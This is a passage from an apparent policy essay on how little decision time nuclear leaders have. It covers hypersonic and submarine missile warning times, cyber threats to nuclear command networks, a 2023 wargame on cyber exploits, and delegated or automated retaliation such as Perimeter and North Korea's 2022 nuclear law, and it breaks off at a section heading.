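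Wright and Tracy's rule for short flights is that a missile on its lowest-energy path climbs to about a quarter of its range. They also assume that the rocket burns for a minute and a half and covers 100 to 150 km in that time. Islamabad and New Delhi are about 700 km apart. If the rocket covers 125 km while burning, the warhead coasts the remaining 575 km and peaks at about 144 km. The climb and the fall each take a little under three minutes, so the whole flight lasts about seven minutes. The same method, corrected for the curve of the Earth, gives about 11 minutes for a submarine missile fired from 1,500 km away. A flatter path would shorten both flights.

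All times in the table are in minutes.

| | Intercontinental missile, ordinary path | Intercontinental missile, flattened path | Intercontinental glider | Submarine missile from 1,500 km | Missile between Islamabad and New Delhi | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 21 | 25 | 11 | 7 | Tracy and Wright for the first three; calculation from Wright and Tracy for the others |
| Detection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Global Zero |
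| Execution | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Nuclear Threat Initiative |
| Left for all other steps | 27 | 18 | 22 | 8 | 4 | Subtraction |
| Assessment, conference, transmission | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | not included | Inferred from Nuclear Threat Initiative |
| Left for a decision | 12 | 3 | 7 | none | less than 4 | Subtraction |

The last row is approximate. Officers who knew that a submarine-launched missile was eleven minutes away would hurry or skip steps, so "none" means that the usual American procedure would not finish in time. The column for India and Pakistan uses American times for detection and launch, so it shows the rough size of the problem but does not describe either country's real procedures.

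The differences between the columns are more reliable. Replacing an ordinary intercontinental missile with a glider leaves the defender five minutes less, flattening the missile's path leaves nine less, and moving the launch to a submarine 1,500 km away leaves nineteen less. Shorter distance reduces warning the most, and submarines had already brought nuclear missiles close to American coasts during the Cold War.

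### What radars and satellites detect

Gliders can still cost a defender time in another way, because ground radars detect them late. A radar on the ground cannot detect anything below its horizon. For an object at height h, the greatest distance at which a radar has a clear line to it is

d = √(2Rh + h²)

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. A glider at 40 km comes over the horizon at a little more than 710 km. A ballistic warhead at 1,000 km comes over it at about 3,700 km.

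At 3.5 km per second, a plausible speed late in a long glide, the glider covers 710 km in under three and a half minutes. The ballistic warhead still has more than ten minutes to fly. These are the longest warnings a radar beside the target could give. Wright and Tracy expect radars to detect gliders at a range of about 400 km or more, which could leave less than two minutes. Radars placed far forward, such as the American ones in Greenland and Alaska, detect both kinds of weapon earlier if the weapons pass within range, but an attacker may choose another route. Hays notes that the United States has closed its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, and that China tested a weapon in 2021 that could approach from the south after flying partway around the Earth.

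Satellites largely make up for this. An intercontinental glider needs a rocket as large as a ballistic missile's, and infrared satellites detect the exhaust just as easily. They can probably follow the glide too, because air friction heats the glider's surface to well over 1,000 degrees, whereas a ballistic warhead coasting through space is usually near or below freezing. Tracy and Wright calculate that if a glider begins its glide at 6 km per second, the older American satellites could detect it for the first 19 minutes, about three quarters of its longest possible glide. The newer satellites should be able to detect it for nearly the whole glide.

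In 2020 a senior Pentagon official said that hypersonic weapons were at least 20 times dimmer than the targets the newer satellites could track. Tracy and Wright reply that he compared a glider with a rocket's exhaust, when he should have compared it with the faintest object the sensors can detect. They are less certain what that limit is. For the newer satellites they rely on a 2004 study of a hypothetical system, because the real figures are mostly secret. The older satellites also have a poor view of the polar regions, where a glider could appear up to half as bright.

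A glider is unlikely to arrive without warning, but it may delay confirmation of an attack. The American two-sensor rule requires radar to confirm what satellites detect. Radar can confirm a ballistic missile attack with many minutes to spare, but it might confirm a glider attack only after the time for a decision had passed. In that case, a president would have to act on satellite data alone or wait.

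### Not knowing where it will land

Tracking an ordinary ballistic warhead for a few minutes shows roughly where it will land. A glider can turn, so its target stays uncertain for longer, and a leader may not know whether it is heading for the capital, a missile field or an air base.

However, a glider loses speed and range when it turns. Wright and Tracy calculate that a glider moving at 4 km per second must build up a sideways speed of about 1.7 km per second, itself hypersonic, to change direction by 25 degrees. It does this by banking, which leaves less lift to hold it up, so it sinks into thicker air and slows down. By the time a glider had become too dim for the newer satellites to see, it could turn aside by at most about 200 km and fly on for about 400 km. The area it could still reach would be about the size of Pennsylvania, so defenders would know which part of the country it was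 going to hit but not which base.

Leaders may also not know what warhead an incoming weapon carries. Klare (2023), in *Assessing the Dangers*, worries about hypersonic strikes early in a conventional war, when an attacker would want to destroy radars, missile batteries and command posts. The defender might mistake these strikes for the start of a nuclear attack and fire its own nuclear weapons. Faster assessment would not help much, because no sensor can tell a nuclear warhead from a conventional one in flight.

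### The weapons in service

The table lists the main Russian, Chinese and American weapons, with the figures Wright and Tracy reported in 2023. The details of the Avangard's rocket and the DF-17's warhead are from Klare.

| Weapon | Type | Reported speed and range | Status in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avangard (Russia) | Nuclear glider on an SS-19 missile | Mach 20 or more, intercontinental | Deployed |
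| Kinzhal (Russia) | Air-launched ballistic missile with steering fins | Mach 10, up to 1,500 km | Russia has fired it at Ukraine |
| Tsirkon, or Zircon (Russia) | Cruise missile | Mach 6–8, 400–1,000 km | Tested; Russia has since fired it at Ukraine |
| DF-17 (China) | Glider, nuclear or conventional | Mach 5–10, 1,200 km | Declared operational in 2019 |
| Xingkong-2 (China) | Cruise missile | Mach 5.5–6 in its first test | In development |
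| Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon and Conventional Prompt Strike (US Army and Navy) | Conventional glider | Mach 10–12 at the start, more than 2,775 km | In development |
| ARRW (US Air Force) | Conventional air-launched glider | Mach 6.5–8 on average, 1,600 km | Air Force did not plan to buy it |

These programmes move quickly, and the entries marked as in development are the likeliest to have changed by late 2026.

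Avangard is the only intercontinental weapon in the table, and it adds little to Russia's ballistic missiles except a way to fly under American missile defences. The others threaten headquarters, radars and airfields within one region, and they leave a commander little time because they are launched from nearby, as older regional ballistic missiles are. The American Navy's version could matter more to Russian and Chinese leaders, since ships and submarines can carry it close to their coasts.

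### Launch on warning, step by step

The minutes in the subtraction matter most to a state that plans to fire before the enemy's warheads land. In the United States, the procedure would run roughly as follows:

1. A satellite detects the exhaust about a minute after launch, while the rocket is still burning. Warning teams at several command centres get the data at once.
2. The teams check whether the signal could be a fault or a harmless event, and look for confirmation from radar.
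3. Officers hold a conference to assess the threat. If the evidence firms up, a second conference brings in the president, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
4. The president chooses an option, and the Pentagon's command centre sends out the order.
5. The missile crews fire about two minutes after receiving it.

The enemy knows where the missile silos are, and the silos cannot move. Any missile still in the ground when the warheads arrive may be lost, so all five steps must be finished before impact. Hays notes that bombers can be recalled but that nobody can disable a land-based missile after launch. A president who orders this kind of launch makes an irreversible choice before any explosion has confirmed the attack. *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* quotes Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, as saying that the system is "designed for speed and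 decisiveness" and not for debate.

The American government has never fully committed itself to launch on warning or given it up. In a directive published by the National Security Archive (2019), the Reagan administration told officials not "to rely on" it in an "irrevocable manner", but also to leave Soviet planners very unsure what the United States would do. Hays describes a similar ambiguity today. The physicist Richard Garwin, who had advised the government on science, thought having the option of launch on warning strengthened deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later a senior Pentagon official under Reagan, attacked it in the *Washington Post*.

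Keeping the option of launching on warning preserves most of the time pressure, even if a government never means to use it, because the government still has to keep its missiles ready, its crews on alert and its conferences short. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) counted many hundreds of American and Russian weapons ready to launch within minutes, and argued that this made a mistaken launch more likely. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997) had made the same case in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, after Russian officers in 1995 briefly took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack.

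### Waiting out the attack

A state can also plan to absorb the attack, find out what happened and then respond, which American planners call riding out the attack. Its leaders then no longer have to decide before the missiles land. The twelve minutes that a submarine needs to fire its missiles also stop mattering, because a submarine that the enemy cannot find does not have to fire before the attack arrives.

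In a statement quoted by Common Dreams (2015), a group of retired American and Russian generals argued that giving up launch on warning would not weaken deterrence, because both countries have forces designed to survive a first strike. They also argued that a crisis would not set off a race to put missiles back on alert. They called launch on warning a relic whose risk now far exceeds its value.

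The argument for waiting is strong for the United States, which keeps part of its arsenal in submarines at sea. Waiting would mean losing many silo missiles and any bombers still on the ground, but the submarines could still do enormous damage in return. An attacker who expects that has little reason to strike first, even if the strike would destroy the silos.

Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, examined a proposal for the United States and Russia to each cut the number of warheads on high alert to about 500. He concluded that this would not lower the risk of a mistaken launch, because it would hardly change how vulnerable Russia's forces were to a first strike. A government that fears losing most of its weapons has a reason to fire early, however many of them are on alert. The numbers will have changed since 2006, but the reasoning also fits smaller nuclear powers.

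Waiting also depends on a command structure that survives the attack, which is why the United States keeps airborne command posts. But Hays notes that these aircraft depend on air bases, in-flight refuelling and airspace the enemy has not closed. Still, spending on them may provide more time for a decision than faster warning software could. Software might give a president another seven minutes before impact, while a successor in a working aircraft could have hours afterwards.

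Launch on warning would leave Indian and Pakistani leaders almost no time to decide for themselves. Even with satellites and launch crews as good as America's, they would have about four minutes to check the warning, confer, decide and send the order. A machine could act within that time, but it would be acting on a warning that nobody had had time to check.

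## Cyber attacks on command networks and how decision-makers respond to them

Unlike a missile, which threatens a headquarters for the few minutes it is in flight, a cyber attack may take years to prepare and do its damage without anyone inside noticing. Leaders might then have plenty of time to decide but no reliable information, or no means of sending an order. Whether faster software would help them depends on what the intruder has done.

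### Spying, cutting, corrupting and imitating

An intruder who only spies on a command network learns where the forces are and how the staff works, but does not change what the commander sees. Software that speeds up decisions does not prevent this, though software that watches the network for intruders might. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that reconnaissance and sabotage use the same methods of entry, so a government that finds hostile code in its nuclear command cannot tell whether the enemy was only looking. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, also began as reconnaissance. In a crisis, a government that finds such code may well assume it is there for sabotage.

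Staff quickly notice when an attack cuts their communications, because screens go blank or units stop answering, but they still have to work out whether the cause is an enemy or a broken part. Israel reportedly used a cyber operation to disable Syrian air defences during its 2007 raid on a nuclear facility. An attacker can also target a command centre's electricity or cooling. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, expects such outages to be short, because most sites should have generators or manual backups, so an attacker would have to exploit the gap at once. Automation is most useful during outages like these. Software can send messages over whatever links survive and assemble a warning picture from the remaining sensors, although it cannot reach a submarine whose last link has failed.

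If an intruder corrupts the data, the screens keep working but show the commander a plausible, false picture. An aircraft may be missing, or an extra one may appear. A program that ranks targets will process false reports as fast as true ones, so the staff acts on the error sooner. Comparing sensors is a better defence. Schneider argues that altering the data from one satellite would achieve little, because the software can discard a reading that disagrees with all the others. An intruder in the centre where the readings are combined could do much more harm.

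Forged orders can go straight to the people who carry them out. During the Cold War, an East German intelligence officer obtained papers, allegedly from a NATO source, about a secret American programme called Canopy Wing. According to Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, the papers described computer-simulated voices that would give false commands to Soviet aircraft and submarines. The details remain sketchy, and nobody seems to have used the voices in a real operation. A false order would have bypassed the Soviet commander's headquarters, so he might have noticed nothing wrong, and the crew would have heard what sounded like a normal order. Crews can guard against this by checking authentication codes or calling headquarters back by another route, but both take time. Software that carried out orders faster would remove the pause in which a crew might notice something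 odd.

A cyber threat is at least as good a reason to buy spare links and better checks as to buy a faster planning tool.

### Getting into nuclear command

Breaking into a nuclear command network from a distance is very hard. According to Lindsay, an attacker needs long reconnaissance, experts who know the particular equipment, rehearsals, and some idea of how the target's operators will react when things stop working. The attacker also needs a way to send new instructions to the planted code and to find out whether the defenders have noticed it. Almost every cyber operation is custom work for one target, whereas engineers can test a nuclear warhead design once and build many copies. Gartzke and Lindsay report that Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars. It attacked a fuel plant, which is probably an easier target than the command system of a working arsenal.

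According to Schneider, the physical layout of command networks also makes them harder to attack. Tapping a cable usually requires physical access, and the cable may lie entirely in enemy territory. Interfering with a radio relay requires being within range and line of sight, then breaking the encryption. Satellite ground stations are easier targets because they stay in one place. An attacker could also plant a flaw in a component, such as a computer chip, before it goes into a weapon, but this takes years of planning. Access may be getting easier, since armed forces are learning to inject code by radio.

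Few organisations can do all this. Lindsay expects the attacker to be another nuclear power, because anyone who tampers with a nuclear arsenal will want other weapons ready in case the operation fails or is discovered. He thinks terrorists and criminals are unlikely to have much of this ability.

A government cannot be certain that its network is clean. Gartzke and Lindsay reason that if faults like those behind the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 can happen by accident, somebody could at least in principle cause them on purpose, though they add that operators caught those mistakes. The public summary of a 2015 audit of American nuclear command still acknowledged "known capability gaps or deficiencies". Unknown flaws are a worse problem, because testing can never prove that none remain, and a large system contains code and parts from many suppliers. A careful intruder also tries to leave no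 trace, so officials may search a compromised network and find nothing.

Artificial intelligence could speed up some of an attacker's work, because a model can look for flaws in code, write a program that exploits one, and try routes through a network faster than a person can. Researchers test these skills on simulated networks called cyber ranges. Ranges are reasonable for measuring how fast an attack moves once the attacker is inside, but they are poor models of a military command network. Their designers usually give the attacker a starting point and make sure that some route leads to the goal, and the attacker's mistakes have no consequences. A real command network may have no internet connection and may use equipment that no outsider has studied, and one mistake may lead the defenders to change everything. If an attack relied on a doctored chip, AI would not shorten the time the chip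 took to move through the supply chain.

Faster intrusions give armed forces a good reason to automate network defence, which is a much smaller step than letting a program fire a weapon. For example, a program could disconnect an infected computer before a technician has read the alert.

### A weapon that loses its value when revealed

The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay think a hidden intrusion into nuclear command is more dangerous than one the target notices. A state can openly display its nuclear missiles and bases because an enemy who knows all about the missiles still cannot stop every one of them. A cyber weapon, however, works only while the target is unaware of the flaw it uses. If the attacker describes the weapon in enough detail to be believed, the target can repair the flaw, but a vague threat sounds like a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment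 problem and conclude that such weapons are far better for winning a war than for deterring one.

A hypothetical example shows how this could lead to war. Two nuclear states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. While both can retaliate, war would be ruinous, and A would accept a settlement worth only 30. A then secretly disables B's ability to launch. It estimates its chance of winning a war at 90 percent and its losses from fighting at 20, so it values war at 70 (0.9 × 100 − 20) and will refuse any offer below that. B does not know about the intrusion and still offers 30. If it knew, it would give up 75 rather than fight without its nuclear weapons. But A cannot prove that it disabled the system without giving B a chance to repair it, and if B did so, A would again accept 30.

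Other outcomes are possible, depending on what the target detects and whether it can fix the problem. Gartzke and Lindsay examine six of them, including cases where the target wrongly concludes that an intrusion occurred.

| | No real intrusion | Real intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Target detects nothing | Deterrence holds | War becomes likelier, because the two sides disagree about who is stronger |
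| Target detects an intrusion but cannot fix it | The enemy can bluff, or the target may strike while it believes it still can | The enemy can briefly demand concessions, or the target may strike while it believes it still can |
| Target detects an intrusion and fixes it | Mistrust grows | Mistrust grows |

They consider pairs of unequal states the most dangerous, with the United States and North Korea as their main example. The stronger state is able to break into the weaker state's command network and strongly tempted to do so, since disabling a small arsenal could save its own cities. The weaker state may go to the brink of war because it still trusts a deterrent that no longer works.

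The argument holds only if the attacking leader would risk losing a city on code that nobody has tried on the real system, though, which is a lot to assume. The advantage may also be less fragile than the pure version of the theory assumes. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that malicious code buried in hardware could take so long to remove that an attacker could reveal it and still make demands for a while. They also think a target that learned of its weakness might back down rather than attack.

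Lindsay later listed 21 ways cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation. Most require someone to panic, misread a signal or make some other error. He called the commitment problem the most dangerous because it could lead even leaders who reason clearly into war. He also stressed that all 21 are very unlikely.

The theory complicates the idea that cyber threats push states toward automation, because a government cannot respond to an intrusion it has not noticed. It can respond only to a general suspicion that somebody may already be inside its network, which Gartzke and Lindsay expect every nuclear power to develop eventually. A state that arranged for automatic retaliation would be responding to that suspicion, long before any particular attack.

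### The 2023 wargame

Nobody has data on how leaders behave when they learn that an enemy can disable their nuclear weapons. Schneider and colleagues tried to produce some by running a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. They ran it at universities, military colleges and a nuclear weapons laboratory, in Norway, Argentina and Thailand, and online. Of the players, 71 percent were American, and more than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience. About one in six had some expertise in nuclear weapons, and a similar share knew about cyber operations.

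Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a country called Our State, with a head of state, a defence minister and other advisers. Its neighbour, Other State, was equally strong and also had nuclear weapons. In scenario 1, Other State stirred up an uprising in a border region, took control of it and threatened to defend it by any means, including nuclear ones. In scenario 2, Other State invaded Our State, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first. Teams wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from sixteen listed actions and explaining their aims. Each player then filled in a survey.

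The organisers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had an exploit, a way to break into Other State's nuclear command and stop it from launching. Some had a vulnerability that let Other State do the same to them. Some had both, and a control group had neither. The descriptions of the exploit and the vulnerability were almost identical. Each attack had a high probability of success, would last for an unknown time, and might eventually be traced to its source.

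There were three predictions. Vulnerable teams might use their weapons early because they feared losing control of them. They might instead hold back because they doubted the weapons would work. Or teams with an exploit might become overconfident and cause trouble.

| | Exploit only | Exploit and vulnerability | Vulnerability only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert, scenario 1 | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
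| Used the exploit, scenario 2 | 82% | 92% | had none | had none |
| Used nuclear weapons, scenario 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Used nuclear weapons, scenario 2 | 21% | 11% | 0 | 0 |

The results fit the prediction about overconfidence best. No team without an exploit used nuclear weapons, even in scenario 2, when almost every team was fighting a conventional war and 81 percent had put their nuclear forces on alert. However, each condition had only about 29 teams, and slightly fewer in scenario 2 because the groups in Thailand played only the first. In the two exploit conditions, 21 percent is therefore five or six teams and 11 percent is about three, a difference that could easily be chance. Chance is a weaker explanation for the difference between teams with and without an exploit. If the exploit had no effect, the probability that all eight or nine teams that used nuclear weapons would be in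 the two exploit conditions is less than 1 in 200.

Players liked the exploit so much that just over 30 percent of the teams without one wrote it into their scenario 2 plans anyway. Many thought it less provocative than an air strike because it was covert. The exploit also seemed to encourage other attacks. In scenario 2, 43 teams explicitly described a plan to disable Other State's nuclear forces. Twenty of them relied on the exploit, and another 19 combined it with conventional attacks such as air strikes or special forces raids. Only four planned conventional attacks without it.

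Having a vulnerability in their own command network did little to discourage teams from using an exploit once the crisis became serious. Teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability used the exploit about half as often as teams with only the exploit in scenario 1, but slightly more often in scenario 2. One team with both reasoned that it had to assume its own nuclear command was compromised, so it should attack the enemy's to buy time.

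### How vulnerable teams responded

Among players whose teams had only a vulnerability, 60 percent in scenario 1 and 48 percent in scenario 2 said it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Several explained that they doubted their weapons would work. No team cited fear about the vulnerability in its plan as a reason for using nuclear weapons. Colleagues could also be a restraint. When one head of state pressed for a nuclear strike, the rest of the cabinet overruled and "impeached" the player.

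Some vulnerable teams looked for ways to keep their ability to retaliate, and their plans are the part of the game most relevant to automation. One team wanted to "emphasize dead hand orders", which would take effect if its leaders were cut off. Another planned to protect its nuclear command by bringing it "to an autonomous level". A third gave lower commanders authority to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on nuclear command, and planned to tell Other State about this. Schneider and colleagues interpret these plans partly as attempts at deterrence, since an enemy has less reason to cut command links if it knows the weapons will fire anyway.

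The third plan is especially alarming because it allows a nuclear response to a cyber attack. A local commander who lost contact would have to judge whether the cause was an enemy, a solar storm or a failed router, and could not consult the people best able to tell. Automatic launch has a similar weakness because it would give computers more authority, when the team had just learned that an enemy could get into its computers.

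It is hard to say how common such plans were, because Schneider and colleagues write only that "many" vulnerable teams chose delegation or automation, without reporting a percentage or separating the two. They support this with a handful of quotations from written plans and surveys. They also do not compare vulnerable teams with the others on this point, although random assignment would have made that comparison a direct test of whether a threat to command causes people to automate.

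The quotations do not all support the same conclusion either. One player wrote that the vulnerability encouraged "devolution and autonomy of nuclear command" and, in the next sentence, a move back to analogue equipment. That move is a sensible response to a cyber threat, but it means using less software. Other teams planned to patch the flaw, even though they had been told it was unclear how to do so.

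The design limits the conclusions in other ways. There was no live opponent, so a team that attacked Other State's nuclear command never faced a response, and the game could not test Gartzke and Lindsay's idea that two sides with different information would blunder into war. The cyber weapon was also unrealistically strong. Schneider and colleagues chose it deliberately because earlier studies had found that cyber operations hardly affect crises, and they wanted to make an effect as likely as possible. They say such a weapon is unlikely to exist unless a state builds a highly centralised command network with very few backups. The vulnerable teams' restraint is more impressive because they faced about the worst threat of this kind imaginable. Real leaders, who would have to live with the consequences, might be more cautious than the players, or more frightened.

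### The shape of the network

Every team in the game faced the same all-or-nothing weapon. In a 2026 article, Schneider argues that whether a real weapon could come close to that depends on how a state has built its network. If all the data pass through one centre, disabling that centre disables the whole network, but a network with many small centres and several routes between them, like the internet, loses only a little with each attack.

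Suppose an attacker has a 30 percent chance of breaking into any one command centre. A state with a single centre then has a 30 percent chance of losing its command. If it has three centres and each needs a separate break-in, the chance of losing all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3 percent. But if all three run the same software, one flaw may open them all, and the chance rises back toward 30 percent. Spare centres therefore help much more when their equipment differs, though varied equipment is expensive and makes the centres harder to run together.

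For Schneider, the risks also depend on whether nuclear and conventional forces share the network. She sees the greatest temptation to start a nuclear war deliberately where a few large centres serve only nuclear forces, because an attacker can be fairly sure what a strike would achieve. If conventional forces use the same centres, the main risk is inadvertent escalation. A network of many small shared parts is difficult to destroy, but its complexity makes accidents more likely. Many small parts used only for nuclear forces would be the safest but most expensive option.

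An exploit is most dangerous when the target network is centralised, because the attacker then has good reason to trust the exploit. American warning sensors have become more numerous and varied, so losing one matters less than it used to, but their data increasingly go to a few large processing centres. The posts that issue nuclear orders are few by design, and Schneider considers them the hardest cyber targets to reach and the most dangerous if an attacker reaches them.

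Schneider is more worried about attacks on data, which are easier to carry out. In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, a Texas National Security Review interview about her article, she gives an example from her time as a young lieutenant in South Korea. Her job was to watch a screen and call the general if North Korea appeared to be attacking. When a track started moving south, a more experienced colleague told her that only a few sensors worked at that hour and they tended to malfunction in just this way. She could ignore one part of the picture and still believe the rest. With today's many sensors and software combining them, she thinks she would have to believe everything or nothing.

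Artificial intelligence can combine so many sources that it still gives warning after several sensors are lost, but combining them may also leave the officer on duty with no idea how the system reached its result. An intruder who slightly altered the data could mislead that officer or, if someone noticed the change, make the whole system look untrustworthy. Schneider suspects that the confident tone of current AI models would make the officer easier to mislead, which she describes as a subject for a later paper.

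The article is mostly theory, and her statements leave some doubt about which danger should come first. The article calls attacks on data the most likely and most dangerous kind, because they could lead to accidental nuclear use. In the interview, she says that, based on historical evidence, deliberate escalation is the most likely path to war and accidental wars are very rare. Both statements could be true, since a cyber attack might greatly increase the risk of accidental war and still leave it small. The article also notes that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms.

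Her remedies involve much less automation than some of the wargame teams wanted. A government that trusts only a few people with launch authority can still give them many ways to send an order, by satellite, radio relay and cable. It can also harden its few command posts, maintain manual procedures, and teach operators where the weak points are. She told Texas National Security Review that this resilience is expensive and takes a lot of training, but it addresses the broken link itself and leaves the launch decision with the same people.

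## Delegating or automating retaliation when leaders may be killed

Spare links and hardened command posts help only if someone with the authority to give an order survives to use them. A nuclear state that expects an enemy to kill its leader and the successors together can still arrange to retaliate in two ways. The leader can give lower commanders authority in advance, or engineers can build a system that detects the attack and triggers the response. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system combined the two in most accounts, which say that the machine transfers launch authority to an officer in a bunker, who makes the decision.

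### Authority given in advance

President Eisenhower approved a basic authorisation for American commanders in 1957, and detailed instructions followed in 1959. These let a few senior commanders use nuclear weapons against a sudden attack on American territory or forces, or to retaliate for a nuclear attack on the United States, if they had no time to get a decision from the president or could not reach him. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) says that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances.

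Delegation leaves the decision to retaliate with a person, usually a general or admiral far from the capital. That officer relies on what he or she can see and hear, such as explosions, an attack on the officer's own forces, and silence from the president. The president can cancel the authority until communications fail. The authority then takes effect, and only the officer's own judgement can prevent retaliation, because nobody can call to countermand it.

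An officer with authority to retaliate may lose contact with the president and wrongly conclude that the president is dead, or mistake destruction in one region for an attack on the whole country. The officer may also refuse to fire or lack the codes to unlock the weapons.

Giving more commanders the authority to retaliate makes retaliation more certain, but it also makes a mistake more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each commander has a 30 percent chance of surviving an attack with working weapons and a 1 percent chance of using them by mistake during a crisis. With seven commanders instead of one, the chance that at least one can retaliate rises from 30 percent to 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92 percent, and the chance of at least one mistaken use rises from 1 percent to 1 − 0.99⁷, or nearly 7 percent. Real commanders would not err independently, as this calculation assumes, because one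 false report could reach them all. Seven commanders are also probably far more than a state needs if one submarine can already do unbearable damage.

The US government kept Eisenhower's instructions secret for decades, so they could deter Soviet leaders only if those leaders guessed at them. The instructions mainly served to make retaliation possible.

Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, is the most recent case of a state preparing for its leaders' deaths. During the war of June 2025, the New York Times reported that Khamenei had named replacements down the military chain of command and three clerics as candidates to succeed him. Naming replacements differs from delegation because each new commander inherits a post and its powers, while the leader still makes the major decisions.

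Iran launched missiles soon after Khamenei's death in February 2026. Lower commanders may already have had permission to fire, but a surviving leader could also have given the order. In most countries, conventional missile crews also need less permission than nuclear crews, so the launches are weak evidence of how a nuclear state would hand over launch authority if its leader were killed.

### How Perimeter works

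The Soviet Union put Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, on duty in the mid-1980s. Schwartz and Horowitz describe how it works up to the point where an officer takes over. *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, a commentary on North Korea by the South Korean researcher Lee Sangkyu for the Asia Pacific Leadership Network, describes the last step.

1. Somebody in authority switches the system on, presumably in a crisis.
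2. Sensors for radiation, ground tremors and air pressure look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detect one, the system checks whether it still has a communications link to the leadership.
4. If the link is dead, the system assumes that the leaders are too, and transfers launch authority to a relatively junior officer in a protected bunker.
5. A command missile takes off and transmits a firing order to all the surviving missiles on land and in submarines.

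The conditions are fairly strict. A false satellite warning would not meet them, since the system checks for an explosion that has already happened. Leaders can prevent a launch by leaving the system off or keeping a link open, and the officer may be able to refuse.

Requiring two signals makes a false trigger much less likely only if the signals fail for different reasons. Suppose that in a crisis there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the sensors wrongly indicate an attack and a 1 in 100 chance that the link is down for some ordinary reason. If these failures are unrelated, they happen together in 1 in 100,000 crises. But one of Russia's own warheads might explode by accident near a communications centre, setting off the sensors and cutting the link at the same time. If half of the false readings came with a dead link, the chance would rise fiftyfold, to 1 in 2,000.

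Perimeter could also fail to retaliate. An enemy might destroy the command missiles first, or an intruder in the network might imitate a live link to Moscow so that the system never transferred authority. I know of no evidence that anyone has tried.

Nearly all of this comes from retired Soviet officers who talked to Western writers after the Cold War. Bruce Blair described the system in the *New York Times* in 1993, and Schwartz and Horowitz rely on a 2009 article by the journalist Nicholas Thompson. Russia has published no technical description, although the commander of its missile forces told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. There is therefore good evidence that the system and its command missile exist, but much weaker evidence about the sensor thresholds and the system's present condition.

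Accounts also differ on the most important detail, which is whether a person has to order the launch. Schwartz and Horowitz write that an officer receives the authority to launch, but APLN's commentary describes the command missile as launching automatically. The account with an officer has better support, since it traces back to people who worked on Soviet command systems. However, an officer in a sealed bunker with orders to fire when three lights come on may not think of firing as a decision.

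Thompson's sources said one reason for building Perimeter was to reduce the pressure on Soviet leaders to launch on warning. A leader who received an unclear warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. This is a good argument for a state that would otherwise fire early, though it comes from people with an interest in making their work look responsible. It is also consistent with Perimeter's secrecy, because a system meant to calm a state's own leaders does not need to frighten anyone else.

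### Which North Korean text contains the "automatic" strike

In May 2026, newspapers reported that North Korea had changed its constitution to require an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy killed Kim Jong Un. Financial Express' *What is North Korea's new Constitution amendment on 'automatic' nuclear response*, which relayed the story from the *Telegraph*, opens with this claim but then attributes the key words to Article 3 of the country's nuclear policy law, a separate document from the constitution. Article 3 of the constitution defines who is a citizen, according to Pyongyang Examiner's (2026) translation, *Constitution of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (2026)*.

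In September 2022, North Korea's parliament passed a law on nuclear forces. Under the law, if an attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*).

Kwon (2026), in *North Korea adds territorial clause, expands nuclear powers*, reports that Article 89 of the constitution gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate authority over their use to a national nuclear command body. The Korea Herald's *N. Korea removes 'unification' reference from constitution*, based on a reading of the document itself, likewise mentions a power to delegate but no automatic strike. North Korea put the full text online in November 2026. It largely matches the version Seoul released in May, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North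 Korea unveils revised constitution reflecting 'two hostile states' policy*, and the omissions the newspaper found concern the cabinet and lay judges.

| Text | Subject | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 nuclear forces law, Article 3 | Nuclear command | Kim has sole command; a strike follows "automatically" if an attack endangers the command system |
| 2026 constitution, Article 3 | Citizenship | Nothing about nuclear weapons |
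| 2026 constitution, Article 89 | Kim's military powers | Kim commands the nuclear forces and may delegate their use to a command body |

It is easy to mistakenly place the automatic strike mechanism in North Korea's constitution rather than in the 2022 law, because the two documents concern the same people. The command body in Article 89 of the constitution appears to be the one that the 2022 law created, with members appointed by Kim. The headline of Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* makes this mistake, but the article itself distinguishes the two texts.

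North Korea's automatic clause is more than three years older than the strike on Iran's leaders, so that strike cannot have caused it. In 2022 the threat to North Korea's leaders came from South Korea, which had a plan called Kill Chain for striking before a North Korean launch and another for massive retaliation against the leadership. Kim cited Kill Chain as a sign of the worsening situation when the law passed, according to *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive*, a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News.

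The attack on Iran that killed Khamenei may have influenced the delegation clause, which North Korea adopted just over three weeks later, on 23 March 2026. Bulin thinks the constitutional changes were probably a response to that attack and to the American seizure of Venezuela's president in January. But Kim had ordered other changes to the constitution in January 2024, so a revision was coming anyway, and nobody outside Pyongyang knows when the clause was added to the draft.

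### Whether "automatic" means a machine

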